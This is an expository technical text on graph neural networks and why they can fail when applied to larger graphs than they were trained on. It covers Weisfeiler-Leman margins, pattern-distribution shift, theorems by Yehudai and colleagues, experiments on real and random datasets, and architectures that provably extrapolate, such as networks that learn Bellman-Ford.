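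Even when colour refinement tells all the graphs apart, there may be no flat boundary between the classes. Suppose the task is to decide whether the two components of a graph are alike, and the data contains two triangles, two separate edges, and a triangle beside an edge. In raw counts, the histogram of the mixed graph lies halfway between the other two, so no flat boundary can put it on the "no" side and the others on the "yes" side, although one round of colour refinement tells all three apart. For every n from 10 upwards, *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* constructs sets of graphs with at most n nodes that one round tells apart completely, but that no flat boundary on the histograms can classify after any number of rounds. Marking the nodes that lie in one suitable subgraph makes the same sets separable by a flat boundary. Such graphs can also be used to build data on which this kind of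 classifier does no better than guessing on new graphs.

These bounds do not cover a network whose readout ends in a non-linear neural network, because the decision boundary can then be curved. Such a network could classify the three graphs above correctly, but it could also fit any labels for them, so the margin would no longer limit its capacity.

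## Predicting failure on larger graphs

The bounds in the previous section assume that new graphs come from the same source as the training graphs. But people often train a network on small graphs and use it on much larger ones, because large graphs are difficult to label. For a hard optimisation problem, for example, labelling a large graph means solving the problem on it. Large graphs can contain patterns that never occur in training, and the training data doesn't determine the network's output on them.

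How much the patterns change depends on the kind of graph. Atoms in a molecule have few neighbours, however large the molecule is. In the preferential attachment model of social networks, new nodes tend to join nodes that already have many neighbours, so the largest degree grows with the graph.

### Measuring the shift

The following check needs no labels for the target graphs.

1. Set d to the number of message-passing layers and start from the features that the network receives. For a mean or max network, use mean or max patterns.
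2. Colour the training graphs and the target graphs for d rounds with one shared dictionary.
3. Find the patterns that occur only in the target graphs. Record the share of target nodes that have such a pattern and the share of target graphs that contain such a node.
4. For each pattern, take the difference between its share of the training nodes and its share of the target nodes. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the total variation distance. It is 0 if every pattern is equally common in both sets and 1 if the sets have no pattern in common.
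5. Split the training graphs at random into two halves and measure the distance between them.

Suppose the triangle with a tail is the only training graph, and the only target graph is the earlier tree with edges A–B, B–C, B–D, D–E and E–F, without its colours. The 2-patterns are:

| Degree; neighbours' degrees | Share in training | Share in target |
|---|---|---|
| 2; 2, 3 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| 3; 2, 2, 2 | 1/6 | 0 |
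| 2; 1, 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1; 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1; 3 | 0 | 2/6 |
| 3; 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1/6 |

Half of the target nodes have an unseen pattern, and the distance is 1/2. At depth 1, the distance is 1/3 and no target node has an unseen pattern. The distance cannot fall as the depth d grows, because each round only splits patterns further.

Step 5 guards against false alarms. If nearly every node has its own pattern, two samples from the same source also have a distance close to 1, so a large distance between training and target graphs is weak evidence by itself that the network will fail on the target graphs.

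Suppose the correct answer at a node in a node-level task depends only on the node's d-pattern, and let A be the set of patterns on which a d-layer network is wrong. The network's error rate is the share of nodes with a pattern in A, and this share differs between the two sets of graphs by at most the total variation distance. If the distance is 0.1, the error rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

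Whole-graph tasks have no such guarantee. At any given depth, every node in every cycle has the same pattern, so cycles of 10 nodes and cycles of 1,000 nodes are at distance 0. But if each node has the vector h, a sum readout gives 10h for the short cycle and 1,000h for the long one, and training on short cycles does not determine what the final layers do with 1,000h. For these tasks, one should compare node counts as well as patterns.

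### Networks that fit small graphs and fail on large ones

Yehudai and colleagues proved two theorems about unseen patterns. Theorem 5.1 concerns whole-graph tasks that some d-layer network solves. If the training graphs and the target graphs come from two finite collections, and every target graph contains at least one node whose d-pattern never occurs in training, then some network with at most d + 3 layers is correct on every training graph but has an arbitrarily large error on every target graph.

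The proof starts from a network that solves the task by adding up its node vectors and applying a final network M to the sum. The failing network has one extra coordinate. At nodes with a training pattern, it outputs the old vector, with 0 in the extra coordinate. At nodes with an unseen pattern, it outputs zeros, with 1 in the extra coordinate. Such a network exists because suitable weights can give each pattern any chosen output. After the readout, the extra coordinate holds the number of nodes with unseen patterns. The last layer multiplies this number by a constant c and adds the result to the output of M. On training graphs the number is 0, so the answer stays right. On target graphs it is at least 1, so a large c produces a large error. (The constant in the published proof, twice the largest correct answer, can be too small, because M can take any value on the sum over the remaining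 nodes. A larger constant repairs this.)

Theorem 5.2 applies to node-level tasks. For any ε above 0, some network with at most d + 2 layers has an error rate below ε on the training distribution and an error rate of Δ(ε) on the target distribution. Δ(ε) is the largest share of target nodes that a set of patterns can cover while covering less than ε of the training nodes. In the example above, Δ(0.1) is 1/2, the share of target nodes with unseen patterns. Δ(0.2) is 2/3, because the set can also include one pattern that covers a sixth of the nodes in each graph.

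These theorems prove that a network can fit small graphs perfectly and still fail on large ones, but not that training produces such a network. The proof deliberately assigns wrong outputs to the unseen patterns, and any sufficiently flexible class of models contains functions that fit the data and go wrong elsewhere. The condition in Theorem 5.1 is also easy to meet. If a random 1% of target nodes have unseen patterns, a graph with 500 nodes has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one. The theorem therefore applies in many cases where trained networks do well.

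### Counting edges with one linear layer

For one very simple network, one can work out exactly what training does. Yehudai and colleagues consider a single linear layer with a sum readout, whose task is to count the edges of a graph. Every node has the feature 1, so a node's output is $w_1 + b + w_2 \cdot \deg v$. The degrees in a graph with n nodes and m edges add up to 2m, so the network's answer is

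$$n(w_1 + b) + 2m\,w_2.$$

This equals m on every graph only if $w_1 + b = 0$ and $w_2 = 1/2$. But if all training graphs have 2 edges per node, the network fits them exactly whenever $w_1 + b + 4w_2 = 2$. One solution is $w_1 + b = 1$ and $w_2 = 1/4$. It correctly gives 2,000 for a graph with 1,000 nodes and 2,000 edges, so size alone does not cause an error. For a graph with 100 nodes and 300 edges, it gives 100 + 150 = 250 instead of 300.

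Gradient descent from zero weights changes $w_1$, $b$ and $w_2$ in the proportion 1 : 1 : 4 and stops at 1/9, 1/9 and 4/9. These weights give about 289 for the same graph. From random starting weights, gradient descent reaches a wrong solution with probability 1. A penalty on the squares of the weights does not help, because 1/9, 1/9 and 4/9 have the smallest sum of squares of all exact solutions. A penalty on the absolute values favours the right solution here and whenever the training graphs have more than half an edge per node.

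More varied training data also solves the problem. A training graph with 3 edges per node adds the condition $w_1 + b + 6w_2 = 3$, and only the right solution meets both conditions. This argument does not apply to deeper networks with non-linear layers. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks to count edges in preferential attachment graphs of 10 to 50 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 500. The error grew with graph size for networks with two or three layers.

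### Experiments on random graphs

Yehudai and colleagues tested trained networks on tasks known to have a solution by using a "teacher" network with random weights to label the graphs. They then trained a "student" network, with the same architecture but twice the width, to reproduce the labels. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each pair of nodes was joined by an edge with probability p = 0.3. The student's error on other small graphs was practically zero in every run.

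With p fixed at 0.3, the error grew steadily as the test graphs grew from 50 to 150 nodes. Lowering p on larger graphs to keep the average degree constant made the error much smaller. Including larger graphs in training also helped, and more so as their sizes approached those of the test graphs. On test graphs with 100 nodes and p between 0.05 and 0.5, the error was lowest at p = 0.15, where the average degree is about 15, close to the training graphs' average of 13.

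The next table shows the errors of three-layer networks on graphs with 100 nodes. "Plain" is the linear sum layer followed by ReLU. The error scale differs between tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Network | p = 0.3, degree doubles | p = 0.15, degree stays similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of each node | plain | 348 | 0.0012 |
| Degree of each node | GIN | 73 | 0.33 |
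| Number of edges | plain | 1,800,000 | 5.1 |
| Number of edges | GIN | 420,000 | 6.7 |
| Teacher's output for each node | plain | 3,500 | 0.02 |
| Teacher's output for each node | GIN | 1,384 | 0.96 |
| Teacher's output for the graph | plain | 18,000 | 0.04 |
| Teacher's output for the graph | GIN | 5,487 | 0.04 |

The errors in the third column vary between runs by more than their average, but they differ from the errors in the last column by far more than that. The failure was worse in deeper networks. The plain network's error in estimating the largest clique rose from 402 with one layer to 2,325 with three when the degree doubled, but only from 96 to 119 when the degree stayed similar.

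Yehudai and colleagues conclude that failure follows the discrepancy between pattern distributions. The results support this only if "discrepancy" means how far the patterns move, because the share of unseen patterns is nearly the same in both columns. A node's 3-pattern in these graphs records the degrees of about 14 neighbours and, for each neighbour, the degrees of about 14 more nodes. Hardly any two nodes share a 3-pattern, even within the training set. Nearly all 3-patterns in the target graphs are therefore unseen at either value of p, and Theorem 5.1 provides a failing network for both. The trained networks failed badly only when the average degree rose from 13 to 30, and did much better when it rose from 13 to 15. A graded measure such as the Tree Mover's Distance, which the bounds in *Graph Representational Learning* use, fits these results better than counting exact matches.

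Other experiments also show that unseen patterns do not always cause failure. *Going with the Flow* (2025) trained graph networks to estimate each participant's contribution to the flow through a network. GINE, a version of GIN that uses edge features, generalised across sizes best on complete graphs. Every node in a complete graph with n nodes has degree n−1, so complete graphs of different sizes have no 1-pattern in common. GINE did not generalise across graphs of different densities.

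In *GraphUniverse* (2025), networks trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes performed only about 2% worse at finding communities in graphs of up to 700 nodes. GIN learned to count triangles in the small graphs but failed on larger ones. Since no message-passing network can count triangles in general, it probably relied on some other property that correlates with the triangle count at the training sizes. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) trained models of processes such as epidemics on 64-node graphs and tested them on graphs of up to 8,192 nodes. The models generalized well when nodes had fairly similar numbers of neighbours, but poorly when a few nodes had very many, except for processes whose values do not grow with the size of the graph.

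### Seven real datasets

Yehudai and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on the smallest 50% of the graphs in seven datasets and tested them on the largest 10%. Deezer, Twitch and IMDB contain social networks, NCI1 and NCI109 contain molecules, and Proteins and D&D contain proteins. The table gives the total variation distance and the accuracies in per cent. The last column shows the accuracy of always predicting the most common label among the large graphs.

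| Dataset | Distance | Small graphs | Large graphs | Large graphs, after pretraining | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 1 | 56.5 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 65.0 |
| Twitch | 1 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 64.5 | 58.1 |
| IMDB | 0.99 | 63.2 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 55.6 |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 84.7 | 90.2 |
| NCI1 | 0.16 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 80.8 |
| NCI109 | 0.16 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 78.6 |
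| D&D | 0.15 | 71.1 | 76.3 | 74.9 | 79.7 |
| Average | | 70.0 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 72.6 |

The link between distance and lost accuracy is weak. The three social networks have distances close to 1 and lose 7 to 15 points. But NCI1, with a distance of 0.16, loses 9.6 points, while Proteins, with 0.48, loses none. The correlation between distance and loss is about 0.47, which can easily arise by chance with only seven datasets.

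One reason may be that the distances are for 2-patterns, although the networks have three layers. The distances between 3-patterns are at least as large and could rank the datasets differently. The class balance also changes with graph size. On NCI1, 62% of the small graphs but 19% of the large ones belong to the first class, and on Proteins the share rises from 42% to 90%. A network can therefore gain or lose accuracy on large graphs because it is better at one class than the other, and we cannot tell from these numbers how much of the change comes from that and how much from new patterns.

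*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* describes the question of which structural statistics control transfer between sizes as still open. It cites a rival explanation by Li and colleagues, who attribute performance losses on biological graphs 2 to 10 times larger than the training graphs to changes in properties such as average cycle length. Nobody has established this explanation outside biological graphs. If it is right, comparing d-patterns can miss the cause, since graphs with different cycle lengths can have identical d-patterns.

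### Training with large graphs

Yehudai and colleagues tried to prepare networks for unseen patterns by pretraining them on small and large unlabelled graphs. For every node, the network learned to predict how many vertices with each feature are on each level of the node's unfolding tree. They then fixed the message-passing weights and trained only the final classifier on the labelled small graphs. This raised the average accuracy on large graphs from 63.5% to 67.5%, with gains on six of the seven datasets. Four other pretraining tasks, such as reconstructing hidden node features, lowered the average to between 57% and 60%. Training on the tree counts and the labels together gave 63.6%, practically no gain.

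Pretraining on patterns is not a reliable remedy. The improvement is modest, and the results vary a lot between runs (by 11.7 points on NCI1). On eight other molecule tasks, the pretrained networks averaged 70.9% and the ordinary ones 71.9%. On random graphs, pretraining cut the error on the teacher's graph outputs from about 30,000 to 809, but it left the error in counting edges at 1.9 million and raised the error in predicting degrees from 363 to 1,580.

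Labelled large graphs help much more. In the same random-graph experiments, adding one labelled graph of the target size reduced the edge-counting error from 1.9 million to 679, and adding ten reduced it to 43. The error in predicting degrees fell from 363 to 0.27 with one graph and 0.018 with ten. On the seven real datasets, accuracy also rose with each addition of labelled large graphs, and with ten of them, pretraining no longer made a clear difference.

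### Architectures that match the answer

Some networks provably work on graphs of every size after training on a few small ones. The best-understood examples learn the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths from a marked source node. Each node stores the length of the shortest path found so far. In every round, it adds each neighbour's stored value to the length of the connecting edge, then keeps the smallest of these sums and its own stored value. A message-passing layer with minimum aggregation can compute such a round exactly.

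Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, first study a one-layer network with five parameters. If every error on eight training graphs, each a path of one or two edges, is below ε/20, the network's output on any graph is within a factor 1 ± ε of the right answer, plus or minus ε. For larger networks with several rounds of message passing, they add a penalty to the loss for every non-zero weight. If the training set contains certain small graphs, a network whose penalised loss is close enough to the minimum has a small relative error on every graph.

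In practice they penalised the absolute values of the weights, which suits gradient descent better. They trained networks on two rounds of Bellman–Ford and tested them on random graphs with an average degree of 5. At 1,000 nodes, the average relative error was 0.0035 with the penalty and 0.018 without it, and neither error changed much between 100 and 1,000 nodes. The gap was wider on a more varied test set that included complete graphs and dense random graphs, where the error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

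*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives more general conditions. There must be a distance between inputs such that, for any chosen radius, finitely many examples come within that radius of every possible input, whatever its size. The rate at which each network's output changes with this distance must have a limit that can be computed from the weights. Networks that stay within a known limit must also be able to approximate the correct answer. If the training loss then penalises networks that exceed that limit, a finite training set exists for which a small enough loss guarantees a small error on all inputs. The proof uses the covering argument from the previous section, but does not assume that new graphs come from the same source as the training graphs.

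This is consistent with Theorem 5.1, where the failing network depends on a large weight that reacts to unseen patterns. The penalty on the rate of change rules out such weights.

Networks that aggregate by mean, maximum, minimum or a suitably normalised sum can meet the conditions. Networks that use ordinary sums cannot if degrees are unlimited. For example, the degree in a complete graph can be any whole number. If a distance limits how fast degree can change, complete graphs of different sizes are always at least some fixed distance apart, so no finite set of examples covers them all. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the linear edge counter uses ordinary sums and still learns the right weights from two graphs.

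The general theorem gives no method for finding the training set, and Wittig and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches a small enough loss. For Bellman–Ford with K rounds, they give an explicit training set of K + 1 paths, but its edge lengths grow exponentially with K. In their experiments, the error stayed at about 0.003 from 64 to 1,024 nodes. A standard network whose input did not mark the source node had errors between 0.82 and 0.99, as expected, since the d-pattern then contains no information about where the source is.

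Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, begin by asking which small and large graphs should count as the same. One answer is that a graph is the same as the larger graph made by replacing each node with k copies and joining two copies whenever the original nodes are neighbours. With k = 2, a triangle becomes a six-node graph in which every node has degree 4. The two graphs have no 1-pattern in common, so their distance is 1. But a mean layer gives the same result on both, and so does a layer that divides its sums by the number of nodes.

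A network transfers between graph sizes if it gives equal outputs for graphs that count as the same and its output changes continuously under a suitable distance between graphs. For networks that meet a somewhat stronger continuity condition, Levin and colleagues bound the gap between the training error on graphs of size n and the expected error in the limit of infinite size. The bound tends to 0 as the training graphs grow in both number and size. All the graphs must be sampled from the same limit object, such as a graphon, which is a function that gives the probability of an edge between any two kinds of node.

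In random graphs with a fixed edge probability of 0.3, on which Yehudai and colleagues' sum networks failed, the average degree grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes. If a layer divides its sums by the number of nodes, the results stay near 0.3 times the average neighbour value at every size. If the degree stays constant as the graph grows, the same division pushes every sum towards 0, so an ordinary sum or a mean is the better choice.

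How well a model carries over to larger inputs also depends on the task. In experiments on sets of points, Levin and colleagues found that mean aggregation carried over best when the answer was a statistic of the whole distribution, and max aggregation when the answer was the largest distance from the origin. In theory, message passing carries over when the answer is the density of triangles around a node, but it did poorly on that task because it cannot compute the density.

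*Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (2026) reports that a linear model using size-normalised statistics, trained on 10-node graphs, kept working on larger ones. Similarly, *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) reports a test error below 0.05 on larger graphs from the graphons its model had trained on, but the error rose sharply on large graphs from altered graphons.

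### When larger graphs need more layers

A network can also fail on larger graphs without any change in the patterns. Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, study tasks in which the answer at a node depends on a neighbourhood that grows with the graph. In a version of their example, each node of a cycle has a random feature, +1 or −1, and the answer is the sum of the features within r steps, divided by $\sqrt{2r+1}$. The best possible squared error with k layers is

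$$1 - \frac{2k+1}{2r+1}$$

for k up to r, where always answering 0 has an error of 1. Suppose r is the square root of the number of nodes. On cycles of 9 nodes, r is 3 and three layers can give the exact answer. On cycles of 100 nodes, r is 10 and no three-layer network can get below 2/3, even if it trains on such cycles. The 3-patterns are equally common at both sizes, so the total variation distance gives no warning.

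Some long computations don't need more layers on larger graphs. PageRank, which scores web pages by repeatedly averaging over their neighbours, runs until its values settle. Wittig and colleagues show that the error after K rounds is at most $\xi^K$, where ξ is the damping factor. With ξ = 0.85, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01 on graphs of any size.

If a task needs more rounds, a network can apply the same learned layer more often on larger graphs. This works only if the layer has learned the right local rule, because errors can otherwise build up. Nerem and colleagues applied their two-round networks three times in a row to cover six rounds of Bellman–Ford. At 1,000 nodes, the error of the network trained without a penalty rose from 0.018 to 0.095, while the penalised network's error stayed near 0.004.

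Wang and colleagues propose a correction for layers that are only approximately right. They keep the learned layer fixed and use some labelled graphs of intermediate size to train a small additional network that adjusts the node vectors between rounds. They prove that this helps on larger graphs if the possible improvement outweighs the error in estimating the correction from few graphs and the benefit lost when the correction is applied to graphs of a new size.
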